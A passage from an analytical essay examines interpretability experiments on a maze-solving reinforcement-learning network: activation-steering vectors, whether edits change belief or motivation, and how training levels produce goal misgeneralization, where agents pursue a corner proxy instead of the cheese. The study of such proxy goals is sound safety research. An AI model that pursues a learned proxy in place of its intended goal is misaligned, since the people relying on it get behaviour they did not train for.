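Adding the vector then gives the network exactly the activations it would have if the path to the corner were open. Peli had already seen that opening such a path attracts the mouse, so it isn't surprising that the edit does too.

This also helps to explain the vector's mixed record in other mazes. The vector from seed 0 worked well in seed 2. In seed 28 it seemed to make the mouse tend to go up and then right, and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. When Turner added the vector from the tiny maze with seed 1 to the much larger one with seed 60, the mouse walked competently to the middle of the maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, so the walls that Turner altered in seed 1 were probably near the middle too, and the vector can only contain nonzero values around those walls. If the vector marks a place in the image where there is somewhere to go,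 the mouse went to the marked place. A vector that increased a desire for the top right should have sent it to the top right of the larger maze. On this account, transfer should work best between mazes of similar size, but Turner's examples are too few to show this.

### Why each edit works in only one direction

Subtracting the cheese vector has a large effect, but adding it has almost none. Adding the top-right vector works, but subtracting it made no difference in the mazes with seeds 0 and 2 and did not reduce the pull of the corner across the 100 mazes. Turner said he wished he knew why.

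A reader suggested that the edits change what the network represents about the maze. Adding the top-right vector would make the network represent a path that doesn't exist. Subtracting it would change nothing, because the network wasn't representing that path in the first place. Similarly, a stronger signal at the cheese's location might not matter if the network already detects the cheese well.

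When there is no overlap, the activations in a maze with cheese are $A(\varnothing, p) + v$. Subtracting the cheese vector leaves $A(\varnothing, p)$, which has no cheese signal, and adding it gives $A(\varnothing, p) + 2v$, which has twice the normal signal. An unaltered maze has no signal for the extra path, so adding the top-right vector gives a normal signal and subtracting it gives the opposite signal. For both vectors, the edit that works moves the layer from one state that a real maze can produce to another. The edit that fails moves it to a state that no real maze would produce, and the later layers respond to this much as they would to the nearest real state.

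This fits the success of retargeting, which adds a cheese-like signal where there is no cheese. It also implies that adding the cheese vector after the cheese is removed from a maze must restore much of the cheese-seeking. ReLUs could produce the limit, as another reader proposed, because lowering a ReLU's input doesn't change its output once the input is below zero. But the limit isn't a general property of these networks, since adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze for the network trained with a 6×6 cheese region.

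A third reader doubted that the illusion of a path fully explained the asymmetry. Somewhere after the halfway layer, the network presumably combines its information about the top right into a score for going there, and subtracting from that score should weaken the pull whether or not the path exists. The reader therefore suggested repeating the experiment at a later layer, where the asymmetry might weaken or disappear. If it did, the edited quantity would look much more like the strength of an influence. At the halfway layer, neither vector can both strengthen and weaken an influence, as one would want for measuring how strongly a shard affects the mouse.

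### Applying both edits together

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. Turner described the effects as roughly additive.

A reader wrote this claim as a formula. If $f$ stands for what the later layers compute from the activations $x$, let

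$$D(a, b) = f(x + av + bw) - f(x).$$

The effects are additive if $D(a, b) \approx D(a, 0) + D(0, b)$. Turner's claim seems to cover only negative $a$ and positive $b$, with neither too large. The evidence for it is a set of example mazes, with no measurement of how closely the two sides of this approximation agree.

The two vectors' effects on a probability can't always be additive. Suppose the mouse takes the branch to the corner with probability 0.3, subtracting the cheese vector raises this to 0.9, and adding the top-right vector raises it to 0.6. Adding both gains to 0.3 would give an impossible probability of 1.2. The effects might still be additive in the scores that the network turns into probabilities. They can also look additive if the two vectors change the mouse's moves in different parts of the maze. In the maze with seed 0, the cheese is on the left, while the top-right vector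 mostly changes the arrows in the upper right.

The combined edit shows that changes to the cheese's signal and the corner's signal at the halfway layer need not interfere with each other. But when the cheese is far from the top right, the convolutional structure almost guarantees this, because the two vectors have their nonzero values at different positions on the grid. The edited activations are then those for a maze with no cheese and an open path to the corner. Any network that could handle such a maze would go to the corner, even if its later layers ranked all destinations on a single scale.

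Weakening each influence in turn and finding that the other survives would be more convincing. Subtracting the cheese vector shows this in one direction, since the mouse loses interest in the cheese but still navigates to the top right. Showing it in the other direction would take an edit that removes the pull of the corner while the mouse still goes to the cheese at least as often as before. The top-right vector can't provide that edit, because subtracting it does nothing. At a decision square, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector both push the mouse away from the cheese and towards the corner, so applying them together doesn't test the two influences against each other.

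## Do the edits change what the network pursues, or only where it sees cheese?

Mini and colleagues write that their edits steered which goals the network pursued. They call the activations they can edit the network's "internal motivational API", after the interfaces that let one program control another. But a mouse that heads for a new place may still be seeking cheese, with wrong information about where the cheese is. Similarly, a man who hears that his favourite café has moved will walk to the new address even though his taste in coffee hasn't changed.

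### Belief or motivation?

A reader commenting on the first post by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The reader thought belief was at least as likely, since moving the cheese would most obviously change the network's model of the cheese's location.

Peli replied that the channels act as perceptual gates, each leading to a slightly different circuit for pursuing cheese. Peli thereby concedes part of the objection, because editing a gate doesn't change the circuit behind it.

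Turner instead counts a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change in its cheese-seeking motivation. He defines that motivation, roughly, as the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some part of the maze, with the target depending on where the cheese is, if there is any. He added that every motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that aren't motivations themselves, and that people who see such a reduction for the first time will wonder where the motivation really is.

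Turner is right about the reduction, but it doesn't answer the reader's question. You can make a thermostat turn the heating off by warming its thermometer with your hand or by turning down its dial. Both parts belong to the mechanism that keeps the room at 20 degrees, but only the dial sets the temperature that the mechanism works towards. Turner's definition makes channel 55 part of the cheese-seeking mechanism, but it doesn't establish whether the channel is more like the thermometer or the dial.

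The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to something simpler and that changing a belief can redirect behaviour. But the reader doubted that such edits would give dependable control of a more capable agent, because if an agent is smart enough and makes complicated enough plans, there is no reliable way to work out which belief will produce a given behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. A household robot given the false belief that its owner asked for this might sort the balls, or it might ask the owner why. The reader thought that other parts of an agent might allow dependable control, and would reserve the word "values" for those. The classic example is a utility function, though the reader accepted that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

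Turner agreed that redirecting a very capable AI by editing its internal target wasn't practical, and said this wasn't his main interest in the research. He wanted to understand the structure of learned motivational circuits so that he could learn which motivations a training process tends to produce and how to design training accordingly. He also hoped to find new techniques for interpreting and steering AI systems.

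That answers the worry about control, but it makes the original question more pressing. Someone who wants to edit a network may not care whether an edit works through belief or motivation, but someone studying how training forms motivations needs to know whether the circuits are motivational. One forecaster saw this difficulty before the results came out, and gave only about a 12% chance that anyone could edit what the network was trying to do, beyond changing where it perceives the cheese, without harming its general maze-solving.

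### What the evidence says about the cheese edits

A simple model helps to separate the two readings. Suppose that the score for taking branch $b$ at a fork is

$$\text{score}(b) = u \cdot q(b, \hat{c}) + o(b).$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the place where the network registers the cheese, $q$ is 1 if the branch leads there and 0 otherwise, $u$ is how much cheese matters, and $o(b)$ covers every other influence. An edit to perception changes $\hat{c}$, and an edit to motivation changes $u$.

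Let $u$ be 2, and let the corner's pull add 1 to the other branch. The mouse then goes for the cheese with a probability of 73%. This probability falls to 27% if an edit makes the network register no cheese, and also if an edit sets $u$ to zero. So we can't tell from a drop in cheese-seeking, however large, whether an edit has changed where the network sees cheese or what it pursues.

Other results can distinguish a change in $u$ from a change in $\hat{c}$. Doubling $u$ would raise the probability to 95%, but adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. That fits a change in $\hat{c}$, because strengthening the signal from cheese that the network already detects might have no effect. A change in $u$ should also work wherever the cheese is, but each cheese vector works only for cheese near one place. Retargeting fits a change in $\hat{c}$ as well. Mini and colleagues note that the mouse sometimes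 ignores the place they have marked, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, as we would expect if the later layers process the mark as cheese.

So the edits mostly change where the network sees cheese. The team came close to saying this in an appendix to the paper, where they concluded that subtracting the cheese vector probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a location. That conclusion fits poorly with the paper's talk of goals and motivation.

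The cheese influence can still meet the criterion of outcome-directed effect, because the criterion concerns the whole influence, from the sight of cheese to the choice of action, and so depends on $q$. The retargeted mouse meets it, at least where the edit works, by following the corridors to the marked place. The reader's objection does undermine the claim that the team has found and edited a motivation. But even if the edit changed only a belief, the mouse acts on that belief by finding a suitable route, which is good evidence that something in the network is directed at an outcome.

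There may also be no separate $u$ to find. Cheese is the only object in the maze, and reaching it always earned the same reward during training, so training never required the network to represent where the cheese was separately from whether it was worth reaching. A channel marking "cheese here" and one marking "go here" would have had the same values in every training maze, and would have been equally useful.

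### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made similar edits to a network that plays CoinRun, and described the result as blindness. In CoinRun, the agent has to collect a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies. The researchers found features that responded to particular objects in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They did this using attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. They then edited the network's weights by hand to remove the effect of one feature at a time, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

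| Version | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were selective. The one visible side effect, more collisions with enemies moving right, may arise because enemies can change direction. The edit increased failures by only about 39% as much as complete blindness to buzzsaws would (last row). By repeating the procedure, Hilton and colleagues raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as Mini and colleagues concluded that cheese affects the mouse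 through more than the eleven channels.

In their first post, Mini and colleagues called this result conceptually similar to their own, but they described their edit as changing motivation, while Hilton and colleagues described theirs as causing blindness. The failure rates can't justify either description, because an agent that detected buzzsaws but had no tendency to avoid them would hit them just as often. The evidence for blindness is that Hilton and colleagues identified the feature by checking what it responded to. Mini and colleagues found their cheese-tracking channels the same way. This kind of search will find detectors, but it could find something like $u$ only if the importance of cheese varied too.

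The buzzsaw edit is also more general than the cheese vector, because it changes the weights and applies wherever a buzzsaw appears, while a cheese vector hides cheese in one part of the image. Turner initially gave a 70% chance that edits like his would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. He cut this to 40% when he realised that buzzsaws move around the screen, and further results led him to raise it to 60%.

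### Repeating the subtraction at every layer

The reader who compared the subtraction to deleting the cheese from the pixels also thought it could show where perception ends, because planning should have begun at the layer where the subtraction stops working. Turner's team published no comparison of the layers it tried, and no one else seems to have published one for this network.

A comparison would be useful, but it would measure something slightly different from what the reader proposed, because the team subtracts the vector for the start square wherever the mouse is. Suppose the team did this at the last step, on the action scores. If the cheese is to the right of the start and raises the score for right by 2 there, the edit would lower that score by 2 everywhere, even on squares where the cheese is to the left. The subtraction would fail because the signal has changed from where the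 cheese is to which way to move from the current square. Recomputing the vector on every square wouldn't help, because subtracting it would then reproduce the network without cheese at every layer, and the test would show nothing.

So the layer where a fixed vector stops working is roughly where the network combines the cheese's position with the mouse's. Route-finding could well begin there, and identifying that layer would help explain how the network works. It wouldn't reveal a motivation, because the weight the network gives to cheese could affect the signal before that layer, after it, or at no particular layer.

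A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town examined a different network layer by layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of the thesis, describes an agent trained on Heist, a Procgen maze game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. Simple probes identified the object the agent was currently after with 97% accuracy at an early convolutional layer and 99% at a later one. They identified its direction of movement with only 43% accuracy at the early layer, and their best result was 67%, at the second fully connected layer.

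According to the thesis, the network first chooses a target and then a direction. The figures support this only roughly. Direction could already be read with 64% accuracy at the layer where the target was clearest, so the two stages overlap a good deal.

### What "goal" can mean in this network

Some of the difficulty comes from the words "goal" and "belief". A goal usually lasts, as when someone walking to the shops keeps that aim while going around an obstacle. The maze network has no memory, so it can't carry an aim from one step to the next and chooses each action from the current image alone. *Understanding RL Vision* gives an example from CoinRun, where the network also has no memory. While the agent was in mid-air, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. "Belief" is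 no easier to apply to such a network than "goal", because the network keeps no information about an object once it is out of view.

The network also shows no sign of search. An agent that searches considers several actions and takes the one with the best result, so its goal is easy to identify as the standard it uses to compare results. A member of Turner's team thought the network's architecture basically ruled search out, since deep convolutional networks can represent it only awkwardly. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argues that goal-directed behavior doesn't require search, since many people are goal-directed although their brains contain no built-in goal that they consult when choosing actions.

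The remaining option is to define a goal by its effect on behaviour. This can be tested by changing only where an action leads and seeing whether the preference for that action changes too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* contains a small version of this test, using a pair of mazes that differ by a single wall. In that pair and three rotated copies of it, the activations of channel 121, which pushes the mouse up, totalled 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the way to the cheese led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. The signal to move up therefore depended on where the corridors led, as the criterion of outcome-directed effect requires.

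Eight versions of one maze are a small sample. A proper measurement would use thousands of such pairs and count how often the mouse's most probable action switches when the wall changes the first step of the route. A habit of moving in one direction would score close to zero. A network that had memorised a good move for every position would score well without representing any goal, but the criterion concerns only what the influence does.

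### Is the top right a goal or a habit?

Almost all this evidence concerns the cheese. Mini and colleagues report no channels that track the corner as the eleven channels track the cheese. This is only weak evidence against a corner goal, because they looked for activations that moved with the cheese. The corner never moves within a single maze, so their method was very unlikely to find channels that track it. Changing the size of the maze would move the corner. The corner of a 5×5 maze is ten squares below and ten squares to the left of the corner of a 25×25 maze, a shift of about six positions in each direction on the 16×16 grid. If any channel marks the corner, a patch of its activation should shift by the same amount.

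The mouse's behaviour is more informative, and it counts against a simple habit of moving up and right. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse usually finds its way towards the top right. In a large maze, the only route there nearly always includes some steps left or down, so a mouse that simply preferred to go up and right would spend most of its time in dead ends. The empty-maze study also counts against such a habit. The habit should have made the arrows point up and right everywhere, but in the middle of the floor they had no consistent direction.

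A goal of reaching the corner itself doesn't fit the behavior well either. In some mazes, such as seed 0, the mouse stops short of the corner, even though the top-right vector's success there shows that the later layers can follow the route. Training partly explains this, because the corner square was only one of the places where the network was rewarded. The top-right 5×5 region also contained cheese in every training maze, so the network never learned what to do when it arrived there and found none. But this can't explain why a mouse would settle well outside the region.

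Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top-right corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises it. This priority would be a $u$ for the corner, in the terms used above. But then subtracting the vector should lower the priority, and it doesn't. The vector more probably changes which paths the network registers.

The late channels could help settle the question. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined forks in 25×25 mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and channel 73, which pushes the mouse right, was highly active. The mouse went right 98% of the time, although that direction led to the cheese in only 33% of cases and to the corner in the other 67%. The mouse may have been heading for the corner, or it may just have a tendency to move right. Channels that seem to push left or down would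 distinguish these explanations, because they would never activate on the way to the corner if the mouse just had a habit of moving up and right. The study checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

For now, the top-right influence is best described as leading the mouse along routes towards the upper right, but not to one particular square. It is more than a habit of movement, but it meets the criterion of outcome-directed effect less clearly than the cheese influence does. The wall test would work here too, using mazes without cheese. It would count how often the mouse prefers to step left or down from squares where the path to the corner starts with that step. The team's vector fields already contain the data for this.

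### Changing how much cheese matters

To separate perception from motivation, an edit must change how much an object matters to the network without changing where the network locates it. Experimenters do this with rats by letting them eat their fill of one food and then testing whether they still work to get it.

The thesis's experiment on the Heist agent comes closest to such a test. The agent was placed in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without edits, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The objects stayed in place, and the agent could still navigate.

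The thesis suggests that this edit, too, may have changed what the agent believes rather than what it pursues. Activations in this network start strongly negative and rise as the agent collects each object, so adding a constant makes them resemble activations from later in the game, after the blue key has been collected. The agent may therefore go to the green key because the network represents the blue one as already collected. This explanation doesn't cover the red key, and the thesis warns that such edits may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

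The model above suggests a sharper test for the maze network. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the presence of cheese changes the log-odds of taking the cheese branch at a decision square. In the model, $\Delta = u \cdot q$. The test leaves the halfway layer untouched, so the channels still mark the cheese as before, and multiplies each channel in the third block by a single number, the same for every maze and position. It trains only these multipliers, to reduce cheese-seeking on one set of mazes, and then measures $\Delta$ before and after the edit on mazes with cheese in other places.

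If the multipliers have halved the importance of cheese, $\Delta$ should fall by about half in every maze, wherever the cheese is, and the mouse should still navigate to the top right. Adjusting the multipliers in the opposite direction should increase $\Delta$, which adding the cheese vector never did. If the edit hides cheese instead, $\Delta$ should vanish in some mazes and barely change in others. If every setting of the multipliers that weakens cheese-seeking also disrupts the route to the top right, the network probably doesn't store the importance of cheese separately from the signals it uses to navigate.

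## Did the training rewards produce these influences?

The criterion of reinforcement origin requires that particular rewards produced the influences, and that other rewards would have produced different ones. Mini and colleagues can't show this directly, because they studied networks that were already trained. In their first post, they said they were excited to release Ulisse Mini's work on how the network's abilities develop during training, but the paper that followed contains no such analysis.

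Ulisse Mini also trained new networks with the same architecture, and Turner reported in a comment that they behaved similarly. So the 5×5 network's behaviour is probably not a fluke of one training run. But repeating a run with the same rewards can't show what the rewards contributed. The best available way to study that is to compare the 15 networks, which differ in where the cheese appeared during training.

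### Fifteen cheese regions

While the team studied the 5×5 network, Turner deliberately avoided looking at results from the others, so that he could test his predictions on them. He then wrote down an 80% probability that subtracting the cheese vector would obviously work on at least seven of the other 14. By "work" he meant roughly that, in mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese, the subtraction leaves far fewer arrows pointing to it. He describes these examples:

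| Network | Does the mouse seek cheese? | Effect of subtracting the cheese vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | Never goes out of its way for it | Nothing to suppress |
| 2×2 | Rarely | Somewhat ambiguous |
| 7×7 | Yes | Arrows turn away from the cheese |
| 14×14 | Yes, even from across the maze | Less clean: the mouse weakly avoids the cheese |

Turner judged that the technique worked on every network except the 1×1, where it worked only "vacuously", and concluded that he had been too pessimistic. The forecast was right, but it was about an editing technique, not about what the training rewards produced. If subtracting the cheese vector has mostly the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, it should work on any network of this design that responds to cheese, whatever rewards produced that response.

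The middle column is better evidence about where these influences came from. Cheese-seeking is absent in the 1×1 network, rare in the 2×2 and common in networks with larger regions, which matches the trend that Langosco and colleagues found. The networks share an architecture and a training algorithm, so apart from luck in individual runs, the difference must come from where the cheese was during training. The tendency to go to the top right never quite disappears, though. Turner found a few videos in which even the 15×15 network missed the cheese, and he thought the mouse had gone up and to the right.

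Enlarging the region spreads the cheese farther from the corner in large mazes, but it also lets more mazes fit entirely inside the region, and in those mazes the cheese can be anywhere. If the odd sizes from 3×3 to 25×25 are equally common, two of the 12 sizes fit inside the 5×5 region and seven fit inside the 15×15 region. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the 5×5 network seeks cheese far from the corner because training rewarded it for doing so in small mazes or because it generalised from cheese near the corner of large ones.

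### Why the 1×1 network ignores the cheese

The 1×1 network acquired no influence towards cheese that affects the mouse's choices, although it received all its rewards at the cheese. By analogy with Turner's trash-collecting AI, one might expect such an influence, since the mouse was always about to step onto the cheese when the reward came.

Turner's explanation is that the cheese was never relevant to the network's decisions. For any given walls and mouse position, the cheese was in the same place, so removing it from the image would never have changed which move led to reward. In the 5×5 network's training, by contrast, two mazes could have the same walls and mouse position but different cheese positions. The right move might be left in one and up in the other, so only a policy that responded to the cheese's position could get both right.

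The 2×2 network fits this explanation well. During training, its cheese was never more than one square from the corner in either direction, so the cheese's position mattered only for the last few moves. In the maze that Turner shows, the cheese is immediately to the left of the top-right square, and subtracting the cheese vector changes the mouse's move only on the top-right square. The 2×2 network needed to see the cheese for just this kind of move. However, this is only one maze, and Turner chose it because the mouse doesn't go to the cheese in his usual example.

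But irrelevance can't fully explain the 1×1 network's behaviour, because a mouse that always went to the cheese and ignored the corner would also have earned full reward in every training maze. Reward favoured neither policy, so something else must have led the network to favour the corner. Langosco and colleagues attribute such outcomes to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some solutions more readily than others. They expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback.

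In another experiment with the same structure, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Its training rewards fitted "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" equally well, so they can't explain why the agent followed colour rather than shape.

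The 1×1 case therefore supports only part of the claim that the training rewards produced these influences. Getting reward at an object isn't enough to produce an influence towards it, and a response to the object's position forms more reliably when that position affects which action leads to reward. But someone who knew only the rewards could not have predicted whether the 1×1 network would seek the cheese or the corner. Shard theorists hope to predict an agent's influences from its history of rewards, and here they would also have needed to know the network's biases.

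### Do the contexts match the rewards?

If training rewards formed the cheese influence, it should be strongest in situations like those where they formed it. Peli and Alex Turner work out which situations these are for the 5×5 network. While the routes to the cheese and the corner coincide, a rewarded step could strengthen an influence towards either. A rewarded step clearly favours the cheese only after the routes split. In training, such steps almost always happened inside the top-right 5×5 region, so the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. They consider exceptions statistically insignificant, though they have not formally checked the training mazes for them.

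If these steps produced the cheese influence, it should weaken when the cheese is far from the mouse or from the corner. The regressions and the maze edits are consistent with this, and the cheese's distance from the corner has the larger effect. Mini and colleagues describe a maze where the mouse leaves its route to the top right and walks four squares to get the cheese. In another of their mazes, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse won't make a two-square detour.

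The same reasoning failed for the decision square's distance from the corner, where the regression gave the opposite of the predicted sign. Even if that result is a statistical artefact, as Peli and Turner later judged, it doesn't confirm the prediction.

The other networks allow another check, which the team did not discuss. If the cheese influence weakens because the cheese is outside the rewarded area, it should weaken less over the same distance in networks whose rewarded area was larger. The regressions show no such trend, and distance from the corner matters about as much in the 13×13 network as in the 3×3. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the samples were small and networks that rarely miss the cheese provide few failures to analyse.

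The mouse's starting position might also explain some of the pull toward the top right. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so almost any successful journey takes it up, to the right or both. A network trained with cheese anywhere in the maze would also have earned most of its rewards on such journeys, and might have learned to head for the top right by default. All 15 networks were trained with the same starting corner and a cheese region in the opposite corner, so comparing them can't show how much of the pull comes from each.

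### Did training select a goal that maximises reward?

Turner also used the 5×5 network to argue against the common view that reinforcement learning selects policies that maximise reward, with inductive biases only breaking ties between them. In the comments on the team's first post, he granted that the 1×1 network fits this view, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. But he argued that the two policies don't tie for the 5×5 network, because a mouse that merely goes to the top-right region still has to find the cheese there and often gets no reward. If the view were right, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

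Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, some of which would not maximise training reward if pursued alone. He says this falsifies "extremely confident versions" of the view that training selects very strongly for reward-maximising goals.

A reader asked in reply whether anyone holds that view. If reward took absolute priority, the reader wrote, a policy that memorised the training data would nearly always win. In the maze, such a policy would store the best route for each of the 100,000 training levels. The reader had never seen anyone predict this, and thought it clear that inductive biases do more than break ties. Langosco and colleagues, for example, say that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on such biases. But they were somewhat surprised that their agents kept using location as a proxy after it had become imperfect. This suggests that they had, to some extent, expected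 reward to remove an imperfect proxy, even if nobody defended the extreme form of that view.

Turner's argument also has a gap that the reader did not mention. The 5×5 network got the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy came close to maximising training reward. It fails only when the cheese is somewhere it never was in training. A policy that seeks cheese everywhere and a policy that heads for the top right, taking any cheese near there or in a small maze, can both earn full reward in training. So there was a tie after all, and even someone who held the strict view could say that inductive bias broke it.

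The argument does refute one way of predicting a network's goal, which is to list simple goals such as "cheese" and "top right", cross out those that don't maximise training reward, and expect the network to have one of the rest. For the 5×5 network, this method leaves only "cheese", so it predicts the wrong goal. An influence can survive training if it is useful in combination with others, even if following it alone would often fail. Shard theory gives reason to expect this, but so does any theory in which training rewards a policy for its overall performance.

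### Changing the training levels

Later experiments deliberately varied the training levels, which gives better evidence about cause than comparing networks trained for other reasons. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* put the cheese in the top-left corner of most training mazes and away from it in a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The researchers used PPO to train a network based on the same IMPALA design, then tested it on mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

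With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse went to the top-left corner instead of the cheese until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. Langosco and colleagues put their cheese in the top right, and their mouse learned to go there. The two mazes differ in other ways, but this is the clearest sign so far that the location of past rewards determines which place attracts the mouse. A general bias towards the top right in networks of this kind would not explain why one mouse went to the top left.

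A few cheese-dependent rewards may have little effect on training. If the best possible return in a maze is at most 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, the fraction of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. With $\alpha = 0.01$, learning to seek cheese can raise the average return by at most 0.01. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best return may never produce cheese-seeking. This calculation shows only that training can fail in this way, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

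The researchers compared ordinary training with methods that choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the current policy's return. A mouse that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The program stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them, so it repeats the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. With these methods, the mouse learned to seek the cheese even when only 1% of the underlying levels were of this kind, and some versions succeeded with a far smaller share.

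A perfect cheese-seeker has zero regret in every maze. In theory, if training finds a policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ even on the worst mix of mazes, its regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any later mix. Real methods fall short of this guarantee because they must estimate regret and can't replay a kind of maze they have never found. One method could prevent the failure even with $\alpha = 0$, but only when it could edit mazes to move the cheese away from the corner.

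Every training method used the same network and update algorithm, and the mouse always got a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The methods differed only in how often they included levels where the cheese's position mattered, and that difference was enough to determine whether the mouse sought the cheese. This supports the idea that a specific kind of reinforcement event produces the cheese influence.

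The study also confirms that inductive bias matters. In another of its tasks, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. Ordinary training succeeded when only 1% of levels separated the cheese from the dish, compared with about 10% when the proxy was the corner. Langosco and colleagues found that separating the goal from the proxy in 2% of levels greatly improved results in CoinRun. The same proportion of informative rewards can therefore produce different influences, depending on what else the network could learn.

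### Watching the influences form

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed a similar agent through training, as Turner's team had hoped to do with the maze network. In their simple gridworld, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and on a random square in the rest. Using the same kind of arrow plots as Mini and colleagues, they saw three phases:

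1. The agent moved up and left with equal probability.
2. It headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could.
3. It went directly to the cheese.

The second phase looks much like the 5×5 network's behaviour. But the reward rule and the mix of levels were the same throughout, so they alone can't explain why the agent's main influence was towards a place at one stage and towards the cheese at another.

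Elliott and colleagues explain the order by a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They analyse an idealised learner that starts with a spread of possible policies and shifts its weight between them as it gains experience. After $n$ episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of roughly

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where $G$ is the policy's average regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose that a corner-seeking policy has $G = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 2$, while a cheese-seeking one has $G = 0$ and $\lambda = 10$. After 50 episodes the values are about 23 and 39, so the learner favours the corner. After 500 they are about 162 and 62, and it favours the cheese. The switch comes at about 130 episodes. These numbers are invented, but in the experiment too, regret fell sharply as estimated complexity rose.

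The formula also suggests that when two policies both have zero regret, as the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker did in the 1×1 network's training, more experience never overturns the preference for the simpler one. If heading for the top right is simpler than locating cheese anywhere in a maze, this would explain why the 1×1 network ignores cheese and why the 5×5 network did not learn to seek it everywhere. But real networks are not this idealised learner, and confirming the explanation would require measuring the complexity of the maze policies. In the formula, inductive bias does more than break ties, since a simpler policy can be preferred for a while even though it earns less reward.

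### A decisive experiment

A reader of Peli and Turner's study suggested training the maze network with cheese in both the top-right and the bottom-right 5×5 regions, or on 25 fixed squares scattered over the maze. The reader expected either change to produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner thought the scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a cheese influence that works everywhere. He was less sure about the two corners. His first guess was that a mouse that missed the cheese would end up far to the right and either high or low. He didn't know whether this would come from one influence towards the right, two towards the corners or something else. So even when the rewards were fully specified, Turner, shard theory's main proponent, didn't know from the theory which influences to expect.

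This experiment would be a good start. It should include a network trained with cheese only at the bottom right, use several training runs for each arrangement, and keep all mazes the same size so that small ones don't put cheese everywhere. The starting square should also vary, to separate its effect from that of the cheese region. If the rewards produced the location influence, that influence should move with the cheese region. The distances at which cheese attracts the mouse should also change to match.

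A further experiment could test which reinforcement events produced cheese-seeking. The experimenters would save a 5×5 network just before it begins to seek cheese and continue training two copies. In one copy, they would discard the weight updates from steps taken after the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. In the other, they would discard an equal number of updates from steps where the routes still coincide. If cheese-seeking appeared only in the second copy, the unambiguous steps towards cheese would have produced it, as Peli and Turner suppose. If it appeared just as strongly in both, those steps would not have been necessary, and Peli and Turner's account of which rewards formed the influence would be wrong.

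## Would a single goal explain the behaviour as well?

The mouse's tendencies, whatever produced them, might still amount to one fixed set of values that the network applies everywhere. An agent with a single utility function could also go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others if it valued both places and took their distances into account. The maze results favour shard theory only if they are less likely under a single utility function than under shard theory.

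### Fixed values and a discount for distance

The simplest rival gives the cheese a fixed value $V_c$ and the corner a fixed value $V_k$, and multiplies each by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step needed to get there. Peli and Alex Turner considered this explanation when they first watched videos of the mouse. The network has no memory that would let it visit the corner and then remember to come back for the cheese, so we can treat the two targets as alternatives. If the cheese is $d_c$ steps from the decision square and the corner is $d_k$ steps away, a natural rule for the choice is

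$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\left(V_c\,\gamma^{d_c} - V_k\,\gamma^{d_k}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of taking the cheese branch and $\beta$ sets how sharply the choice follows the difference in value.

Suppose the cheese is worth 10 and the corner 12, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\beta = 1$. In the three mazes below, the corner is 20 steps from the decision square, so its discounted value is 12 × 0.95²⁰, or 4.30.

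| Route to the cheese | Steps | Visual distance | Discounted value of cheese | Probability of cheese branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 10 | 10 | 5.99 | 84% |
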